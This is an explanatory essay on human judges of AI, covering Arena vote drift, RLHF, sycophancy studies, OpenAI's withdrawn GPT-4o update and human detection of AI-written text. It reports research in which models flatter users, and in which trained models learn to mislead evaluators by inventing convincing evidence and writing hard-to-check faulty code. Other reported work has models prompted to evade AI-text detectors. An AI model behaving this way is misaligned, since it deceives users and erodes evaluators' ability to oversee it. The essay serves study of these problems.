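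Companies that receive new votes every month could adjust their models to such a change, while a frozen model would keep the style that voters used to like. Its win rate could therefore fall because voters' tastes changed or because its rivals became more popular with voters. Suppose it wins half its battles, and companies then replace its rivals with versions selected on Arena that are 50 points stronger with voters. The frozen model will then win 43% of its battles, although no voter has changed. The Bradley–Terry method can account for this by giving the new rivals higher ratings. But if voters change their verdicts between two frozen models on the same kinds of prompts, neither company's tuning can be the direct cause.

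## When judges approve flattering or wrong answers, 2023–2026

A company can use Arena's votes to choose which version of a model to release, but human judgments affect models more directly when developers use them in training. Developers want this training to improve alignment, meaning how far a model does what its users and developers intend, honestly and safely. But judges' approval is evidence of alignment only when they can tell good behaviour from bad.

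### How verdicts become a training signal

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In outline, it has three steps:

1. People compare answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores usually predicts the choice much as the difference between two Arena ratings does.
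3. The chatbot answers many new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Developers use the reward model in place of human judges because asking people about every answer would cost too much. The model reproduces the judges' blind spots and adds errors of its own. It also keeps applying the standards they had when they made the comparisons, even if their tastes later change.

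Some simple arithmetic shows why training can reward errors that judges miss. Suppose evaluators mark each answer right or wrong. If a share $c$ of the answers is correct, and evaluators approve a share $h$ of the correct answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, their approval rate is

$$A = ch + (1-c)f$$

If 50% of a model's answers are correct ($c$), and evaluators approve 90% of the correct answers ($h$) and 40% of the wrong ones ($f$), they approve 65% of all answers. A developer could raise this to 75% by making 70% of the answers correct. Approval would also reach 75% if the share of correct answers stayed at 50% but evaluators approved 60% of the wrong ones. Training on approval alone rewards both changes equally, and getting more wrong answers approved may be easier.

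### What preference data rewards

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when this isn't warranted. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found it in all of them. When a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

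To find out whether human judges had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from comparisons that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a regression estimated how each feature affected people's choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6%. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, but truthfulness also improved an answer's chances.

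Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2 preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions it still lost 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold these beliefs themselves, so a wish to be flattered can't explain their mistakes. They couldn't look anything up, and the false answers were convincing. (The researchers had made the test hard by selecting each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts.)

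It was less clear how much preference training adds to sycophancy. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but it was already present at the start. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, using copies the developers had published from each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy had appeared by the end of the previous stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

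This shifts some of the blame from the people who compare answers to the developers who choose the examples. Human preferences may still be partly responsible, because developers often take examples from existing chatbots, which may have learned sycophancy through their own preference training.

Agreement can also be the right response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used an AI grader to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. In 12,759 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the winning answer was more agreeable than the loser 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 14.2 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, and 23.4 points when the user had made a moral claim that the grader considered invalid. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries,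 the gap for such moral claims was −2.3 points, meaning the less agreeable answer won slightly more often. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters pick the answer they personally like, whereas the annotators may think more about values.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training can make a model's errors harder for people to spot. They used two small models and two tasks with known answers. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

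For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own.

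Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Each task had 250 questions. On the story task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. On the programming task, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
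|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first case, the error rate rose by much more than approval did, which suggests that evaluators also rejected more of the correct answers.

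The evaluators were no less careful after the models were trained. Readers still used the full three minutes, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs. But the trained models invented more convincing evidence about the stories and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. Judges can therefore become less accurate even when their standards and effort stay the same.

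However, the training had serious flaws, according to Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model didn't see the stories at all. The chatbot therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut short.

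The critics repeated the training with Arena votes, using full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen told them that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full stories either. The critics replied that those judges had other help in checking the arguments.

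The error rates still show how often these particular models fooled people. But the reward model used in training couldn't check answers against the story, so the rates are poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. They are more relevant to tasks where human judges can't check the facts either.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the same month that a customised Llama 4 did well with Arena's voters, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that its own test users had liked. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse.

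OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and how much people use the product. The results suggested that people liked the model, and OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good too. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process had no specific test for. OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

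OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, so it changed the model's background instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may have liked the flattery at first and then tired of it, but the reversal is weak evidence that judges' standards changed. OpenAI didn't report how the same people's ratings changed, and the release reached far more people than the test had.

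OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the update.

### Do people rate flattering answers higher?

Experiments published in 2026 reach different conclusions, partly because they compare flattery with different things. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared flattery with disapproval. Its 2,405 participants either imagined themselves in a conflict or discussed a real one from their past, and the AI either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the endorsing AI 6–9% more and were 13% more willing to use it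 again. Endorsement also left them surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Many called the flattering model "objective" or "fair". These differences could be due to people disliking criticism as much as to their liking flattery.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to praise its objectivity.

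Ordinary chatbots are already somewhat sycophantic, and adding more flattery doesn't seem to make them more popular. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions about things like investments and donations, sometimes after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot supported the person's initial inclination in 62% of its arguments, and a more sycophantic version did so in 77%. Participants found the more sycophantic version very slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again.

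Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also found that making a model more sycophantic didn't raise its ratings. They tested another version, instructed to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, this version was 81.9% accurate, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. Yet participants found it less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They had discussed policy questions or asked for feedback on emails, so they had little opportunity to see its advantage on factual questions. The quality of their final emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

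These findings suggest that people like affirmation up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Across five levels, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic", ratings of warmth generally peaked at the middle level, where the AI was supportive but still balanced. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), the kind of flattery also mattered, as people trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more.

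### Do users tire of flattery?

In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found little sign of the adaptation that Helson's theory predicts, in which people rate flattery lower as they get used to it. People with a sycophantic chatbot consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than people with a neutral one did, and felt more understood. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, faster than in the neutral group.

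Their standards for other people may have changed instead. They ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with others. The difference was related to how closely the chatbot matched the people in their lives in making them feel understood. This resembles the contrast effects in ratings of synthetic voices.

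Some users object to flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT and found serious concern in about 9.5% of them. In 1.3%, people described losing trust, for example because ChatGPT praised everything and its praise had become meaningless. Others welcomed the validation. People who post about a chatbot may not be typical users, and the figures don't show whether complaints were becoming more common.

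Experience may help people discount flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite inclinations closer together, especially among those who used AI at least weekly. These frequent users may have learned to allow for the flattery, or they may have differed from other participants in some other way. But noticing flattery isn't always enough to resist it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot without making it less persuasive.

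None of these experiments followed people for more than a few weeks, so slower changes in taste remain possible.

### What preferences are good evidence for

People's preferences are legitimate evidence of usefulness and often agree with other measures. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to say they would use it again. The ordinary chatbots also improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations, despite their sycophancy. Of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed beforehand, 82% wrongly expected the chatbots to push people with opposite inclinations further apart.

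Preferences are most reliable for qualities that users experience directly, such as clarity, tone and ease of use. Readers know best whether they found an explanation easy to follow. Preferences are also useful evidence of correctness when the judge knows the subject or has the time and tools to check. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could run the programs, but the few simple tests they wrote missed many faults.

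Approval is much weaker evidence of whether an answer is honest, or whether it will cause harm later or to someone else. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the advice they received, but the people they had quarrelled with did not. Collecting more ratings from the same kind of users would only measure their approval more precisely. To find out whether the advice was good, a developer would have to check it against outside evidence, such as the other person's account or what happened to the relationship afterwards.

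## Judges with outdated or expert knowledge of AI, 2025–2026

People who try to tell AI text from human writing rely on cues they learn from systems they have encountered or heard about. When those systems change, a judge whose knowledge stays the same may do worse. This can alter a pass rate as much as judge drift does, even though the judge hasn't changed.

A cue that used to help can become worse than guessing. Suppose a judge reads two answers, one from a person and one from a machine, and assumes that the more colloquial one is human. People write colloquially in 60% of their answers and the machine in 10%. The person's answer is then the only colloquial one in 54% of pairs and the machine's in 4%, so the judge is right in 93% of the pairs where the cue separates the two. Now someone instructs the machine to write casually, and it does so in 90% of its answers, while people write as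 they did before. The person's answer is the only colloquial one in 6% of pairs and the machine's in 36%. The same rule is now right in only 14% of the pairs where the answers differ, because the machine writes colloquially more often than people do.

Many beliefs about AI text can be exploited to make it seem human. Readers have taken personal pronouns as a sign of a human author, according to *LLM or Human?* (2026). *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) describes research in which models, given prompts that exploited such beliefs, wrote text that people judged more human than real human writing.

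### Colloquial Finnish as proof of a human

Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail a Turing test in Finnish. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, they reasoned that models see much less Finnish than English in training, and that everyday Finnish differs markedly from formal written Finnish. Finland also has one of Europe's highest rates of AI use, so many judges should know how chatbots write.

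Segersven and Henttonen ran 36 games in May 2026, with each participant acting both as a judge and as the hidden human for someone else. The judge typed a question, saw the answers of a person and the model together, chose the one they thought was human and gave a reason. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. Seventeen verdicts were correct and 16 were wrong. The other three counted as undecided because the judges had chosen the lowest level of confidence.

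The judges' reasons help to explain the errors. Sixteen judges cited colloquial Finnish, in 23 rounds, and always took it as proof of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. Guessing would produce at least 15 errors in 17 decided verdicts only about 0.1% of the time, though some judges contributed more than one verdict. In one round, a judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. One respondent suggested exercising earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the other as the human because its answer lacked a comma and used the colloquial verb form "mee".

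These judges knew how Finns write, but not that the model could write that way too. Segersven and Henttonen prompted it to use everyday expressions and incomplete sentences. They had ChatGPT itself write the prompt so that the result would depend less on a researcher's skill at inventing a persona.

In earlier imitation games, in which people pretended to belong to a social group, judging by language was consistently the most accurate strategy, because impostors tended to make mistakes in the local idiom. The Finnish judges did slightly better when they relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes. They did best when they drew on what they knew about language models, but they did this in only 24 rounds, too few to rule out chance.

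Judges were right in 52% of the 33 decided final verdicts, but with so few games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 68%. Judges like these could be right two thirds of the time in a larger test. The model passed if the judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance, and a small sample makes such a difference harder to detect.

The software also instructed the model to match the length of the human's answer, which removed another possible cue. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that this may have helped the model, but they can't say how much. Without the instruction, judges might have recognised the model just by its longer answers, which would have revealed little about its command of Finnish.

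Expert judges had done better in an earlier test of a narrower subject. *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025) reports a pilot study in which rock climbers asked questions to distinguish ChatGPT-4 from a fellow climber. The model had the facts and the slang, but it couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The climbers knew from experience what answers on those subjects should contain.

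Physical or sensory experience may not be a reliable cue with newer models. Finnish judges relied on it in 14 rounds and were right as often as they were wrong. ChatGPT 5.2 may be better than its predecessor at describing such experiences, or climbers may have more distinctive ones in common than Finns in general do.

### Information in the text and its use by judges

Judges may fail to recognise a machine because its writing no longer differs from a person's, or because they overlook differences that remain. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by measuring encoding, which is the information a text contains about its source, and readout, which is a judge's use of that information.

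Researchers collected explanations of characters' behaviour in short stories about situations such as deception and irony, first from people and GPT-4, and later from a new group of people and GPT-5. They kept only correct explanations, so judges couldn't identify the machine by its mistakes. Each of about 3,800 human judges then read one story and two explanations, one from a person and one from a model. Half had to find the human explanation and half the AI's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also acted as judges, each on pairs that included its own explanations.

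Zhao and colleagues measured encoding by training a simple classifier on 12 features of the text, including length, typos and punctuation. They measured readout with d′ (d-prime), the usual measure of sensitivity, which expresses how far apart the two kinds of text seem to judges relative to the random variation in their impressions. It excludes any habit of favouring the first or second answer. A d′ of 0 means judges are guessing, and in this test a d′ of 1 means about 70% of their choices are correct. A negative d′ means they tend to choose the wrong answer.

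| Judge and task | GPT-4's text | GPT-5's text |
|---|---|---|
| People looking for the AI answer | d′ = 1.36 | d′ = 0.77 |
| People looking for the human answer | d′ = 1.10 | d′ = 0.27 |
| Same model as judge, looking for the AI answer | d′ = 0.79 | d′ = 2.09 |
| Same model as judge, looking for the human answer | d′ = −1.11 | d′ = 2.01 |
| Classifier | 98.3% correct | 92.5% correct |

The classifier's 92.5% shows that GPT-5's text still differed measurably from human writing. Human judges missed most of these differences, while GPT-5 used them well. Zhao and colleagues calculated each d′ from eight verdicts with a correction for small numbers, which limits it to about 2.6, so GPT-5's score of 2 means it made few mistakes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because the classifier learned from pairs with known sources and GPT-5 was judging its own model's writing, while each person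 saw a single pair and had no practice.

People did significantly worse when asked to find the human answer in a pair than when asked to find the AI answer. Both tasks offered the same information, since identifying one answer also identifies the other, so the difference also suggests a problem with how judges used that information. GPT-4 correctly treated greater length as a sign of AI when looking for the AI answer, but treated it as a sign of a human when looking for the human answer. In the second task, it used the most informative feature backwards, much as the Finnish judges did with colloquial language.

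In both studies, human judges treated long answers as a sign of AI. This worked well for GPT-4, whose answers were longer than people's. GPT-5's answers were closer to people's in length, but had denser punctuation and fewer typos. Judges still gave considerable weight to length and made little use of the features that now mattered more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people may have been applying rules that suited earlier models.

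### Why the lower scores don't establish drift

The fall in human d′ doesn't show that people became worse judges, because different people judged the two models and both the AI and human answers were new. GPT-5's text was also harder for the classifier to distinguish. Its accuracy fell from 98.3% to 92.5%, which corresponds to a fall in d′ from about 4.2 to about 2.9, or roughly a third. People's d′ fell by 43% when they looked for the AI answer and by 75% when they looked for the human one. Changes in the text could therefore explain much of the 43% fall, but probably not all of the 75% fall.

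The reliance on length doesn't prove that judges failed to update their knowledge either. Zhao and colleagues didn't track the same judges across models, and some judges may never have learned how GPT-4 wrote. Judges might have used length merely because it's easy to notice. To test for drift, researchers would have to show GPT-4's old answers to a new panel of similar people. If the new judges scored well below 1.36 and 1.10 on the same pairs, a change in the text couldn't explain the drop.

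Longer conversations also contain clues that people miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, on 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's three-party Turing test. The original judges had identified the human in 54.6% of these pairs. Claude identified the human in 77.9% and GPTZero in 89.4%, although neither could ask questions. Machines given a persona had fooled the original judges most of the time. On those pairs, Claude's accuracy fell to 59%, while GPTZero's hardly changed.

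GPTZero recognised ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Claude recognised it every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than AI in general, because it looks for statistical patterns that a 1960s program doesn't produce.

By late 2026 the best models could identify AI prose with few errors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested 72 models on a sample of 860 documents, including essays, fiction and news. GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who had written the text 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. On a larger set, Gemini 4 Carbon misclassified only one of 9,687 human texts as AI-written. Most of Fable's errors involved human texts that an AI had rewritten or polished, where the correct label depends partly on how AI writing is defined.

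### Expert human detectors

Some people can also detect AI text very accurately. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid annotators to read articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times*, and a model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The annotators received no feedback on whether their verdicts were right.

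Four annotators either didn't use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They recognised 57% of the AI articles but also mislabelled about 52% of the human ones as AI, which is barely better than chance. Their average confidence was still 4 out of 5. The fifth annotator edited AI text every day and made almost no mistakes. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar experience, and together the five experts recognised 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled only 3–4% of the human ones.

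The experts had learned which words ChatGPT overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the nonexperts suspected any fancy vocabulary. Nonexperts also thought that correct grammar suggested a human author, when in fact people made more grammatical errors. The experts then judged four more sets of articles, which tested whether their knowledge would transfer to other models and to attempts at disguise. These are the shares of AI articles they recognised:

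| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| Annotator 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| Annotator 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| Annotator 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Annotator 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Majority of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

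OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, while the experiments were under way. For the last set of articles, Russell and colleagues gave o1-Pro a guidebook of the clues the experts used and told it to avoid those clues. The experts' majority verdict was still right for every article in that set, and it was wrong for only one of the 300 articles overall.

Annotator 3 recognised all 30 of Claude's articles, but then only five of the 30 by o1-Pro and none of the disguised ones. The o1-Pro articles contained contractions, slang and casual words like "just", which Annotator 3 took as signs of a human writer. Annotator 3 never mentioned formality when explaining judgements of the Claude and paraphrased articles, but did so in two thirds of the explanations for o1-Pro. The belief that AI writes formally may have caused no errors while the models did write formally.

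Annotator 2 had a smaller problem with Claude, mistaking a fifth of its articles for human writing and 30% of the human articles for AI writing. This annotator relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary but had never used Claude, which tended to use different words. Three other annotators who were also unfamiliar with Claude did not have this difficulty. They looked for other signs, such as quotations in which every speaker sounded the same.

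The majority vote did so well because the experts relied on different cues, so a model that fooled one of them rarely fooled three. But five people are too few to show how common such skill is, and some of it may come from their work as writers and editors rather than from using ChatGPT. Knowing a subject isn't enough to identify AI writing. In research that *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews, university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones.

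### Training and exposure

Feedback can teach people to detect AI text, according to an experiment with 254 Czech speakers. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and colleagues showed each participant 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Half the participants were told after each pair whether they were right, and they chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others. Only the group given feedback became more accurate during the session. Clark and colleagues' less successful training in 2021 took place before people began judging and gave them no feedback on their verdicts.

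At first, participants tended to assume that the more readable text was human, but they found the human text more readable in only about 30% of pairs. Those who received feedback relied on this assumption less. Those without feedback were least accurate when most confident, scoring below 50% at the highest confidence level. A few were consistently wrong, presumably because they kept using a rule that usually picked the wrong text. Nobody who received feedback showed this pattern, although average confidence was about the same in both groups.

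Evidence that judges learn without feedback is weaker. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected judgments of news items from 1,054 people. Accuracy seemed to rise over the first 15–20 items and fall after about 30, which they attribute to learning followed by fatigue. But about 98% of the items came from machines, so judges would have scored higher just by labeling more items as machine-made. The published figures are also inconsistent, because the 2,318 judgments amount to about two per person, but they report that everyone judged at least five items.

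Seeing more AI text may not help judges detect it either. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites a study in which people who spent more time online and on social media were no better at detecting AI text, though people who scored higher on abstract reasoning were. More exposure to a mixture of human and AI text may even make the AI text seem more human.

### Why some judges adapt

These findings seem to conflict on whether experience with AI helps judges. Russell and colleagues' frequent users were excellent detectors, but Milička and colleagues found that people who often used AI did no better than others, with or without feedback. In Zhao and colleagues' GPT-5 study, people who used chatbots at least a few times a week were better at finding the AI answer. They also paid attention to punctuation and typos and didn't rely on length. But they were no better at finding the human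 answer, and frequent users in the GPT-4 study had no advantage in either task.

One likely explanation is that different kinds of use teach different things. Someone who edits ChatGPT's drafts has to notice what is wrong with them, and sees many examples of text they know a machine wrote, even if nobody corrects their guesses. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes has less reason to study its style, and someone who reads unlabelled AI text on the web may not know there is anything to learn. A survey question about how often people use AI doesn't separate these groups. No experiment has tested this explanation by assigning people to different kinds of use.

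The writing task also matters. Editors learn to recognise how a model usually writes articles or emails, but a model with a persona writes short, casual messages, which are less likely to include the word "testament" or an uplifting conclusion. This may be why chatbot use made no consistent difference in Jones and Bergen's tests. Neither they nor Segersven and Henttonen recruited professional editors of AI text as judges, so it isn't known whether Russell and colleagues' experts would do well in a Turing test.

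Judges also have to notice when a rule has failed. Feedback makes the failure obvious, but a judge who uses several cues may notice without it, because the cues begin to disagree. When o1-Pro wrote informally, an annotator who also checked the quotations and the flow of the argument could still find something wrong. Annotator 3 accepted the informality as a sign of human authorship and had no reason to suspect a mistake, since someone who never learns the answer can't tell an undetected AI article from a human one.

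## Harsher verdicts on unchanged models, published in 2026

Users have complained that almost every popular chatbot "got dumber". Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reports a poll that drew over 1,200 votes, more than 60% of them for the view that Gemini had become worse in recent months. One reader estimated that its answers had become about five times less comprehensive. Another, who used Anthropic's Claude Code every day at work, had last found Gemini competitive in December 2025.

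The first reader may be right that Google changed the product. But the second could have become dissatisfied with an unchanged Gemini because Claude had raised their standards. The poll can't separate these explanations, since readers knew which product they were judging and Google could have changed it at any time. To detect judge drift, researchers need repeated verdicts on unchanged systems from people who don't know which system they are judging. Chatbot Arena had collected over a million such verdicts by August 2024, and Chen and colleagues used them to test whether the judges had changed.

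### When the system really had changed

By July 2023 many users believed that GPT-4 had declined since its release in March, which OpenAI denied. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were seeing more of its flaws now that the novelty had worn off.

That month Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. (This is a different Chen from the one who studied Arena's votes.) These are some of the results from the revised paper:

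| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers", a puzzle about digits | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Writing correct code, ignoring extra formatting | 52% | 70% |
| Answering multi-step questions with Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Giving an answer to opinion-survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |

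GPT-4 had clearly changed, but it hadn't simply lost ability. On the prime-number task, the March version followed the instruction to work step by step and wrote about 640 characters per answer. The June version wrote about four characters and called about 99% of the numbers composite. Half of them were composite, so it was right about half the time. On the programming task, the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Without those marks, it solved more problems than the March version.

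In the first version of their paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou used only prime numbers. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a further test with 500 composites, in which the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version seemed able to tell primes from composites. But the composites in this test had no factors below 30, whereas Chen, Zaharia and Zou later drew theirs at random, and more than half of randomly drawn composites are even. This probably explains why the March version still scored 84% in the revised test.

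AI as Normal Technology concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the paper showed a loss of capability. Such a change can still stop users' usual prompts from working. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

Complaints can also be right when the underlying model stays the same. In spring 2026, users reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. According to Fortune (2026), the head of Claude Code replied that Anthropic had lowered the default "effort" because users had found Claude used too many tokens. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced the complaints to the lower effort setting, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write shorter answers.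 With the last instruction, performance on one internal evaluation dropped 3%.

Anthropic said that at first it found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. A company that dismisses complaints as judge drift could therefore overlook a real fault.

### Comparing each pair with itself

Chen and colleagues started with a public log of 1,795,852 anonymous battles on Arena between 1 May 2023 and 14 August 2024. They kept only votes between frozen models, which were either dated versions that companies had published as unchanging or models with fixed open weights. They counted the March and June versions of GPT-4 as separate models.

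They also excluded 23 names, such as "gemini-pro", that could refer to different models over time. This precaution is still necessary. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the model's balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed.

The remaining data contained 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models. The main outcome was the rejection rate, the share of votes for "both are bad".

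Comparing the overall rejection rate in different months would not show judge drift, because the models changed too. Suppose voters reject a weak pair of models 20% of the time at first and 30% a year later. If three quarters of the later votes are on a stronger new pair, which voters reject 15% of the time, the overall rate falls slightly to about 19%, even though voters have become much harsher towards the weak pair.

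Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each pair only with itself. In simplified form, their regression for vote $i$ on pair $p$ in month $t$ is

$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt} = \alpha_p + \beta \cdot \text{Months}_t + \varepsilon_{ipt}$$

BothBad is 1 if the voter rejects both answers and 0 otherwise. Each pair of models has its own starting level, $\alpha_p$, which accounts for how good they are. The slope $\beta$ therefore measures how much verdicts on the same pair changed per month, averaged over many pairs. $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that affects a single vote, and some versions of the regression add characteristics of the prompt.

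### More rejections, but a stable order in 2024

The rejection rate averaged 17.1% over the period and, within the same pair, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The standard error is 0.18, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 2.1 points. This standard error allows for events that affect all votes in a week, such as news or a fault on the site. Without that allowance, it would have been 0.07.

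A simpler comparison also shows the rejection rate rising. Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, and the rate rose for every pair, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the rate rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month. The fourteen include pairs of small open models as well as GPT-4 against Claude 2.0, one of the strongest pairs available in 2023.

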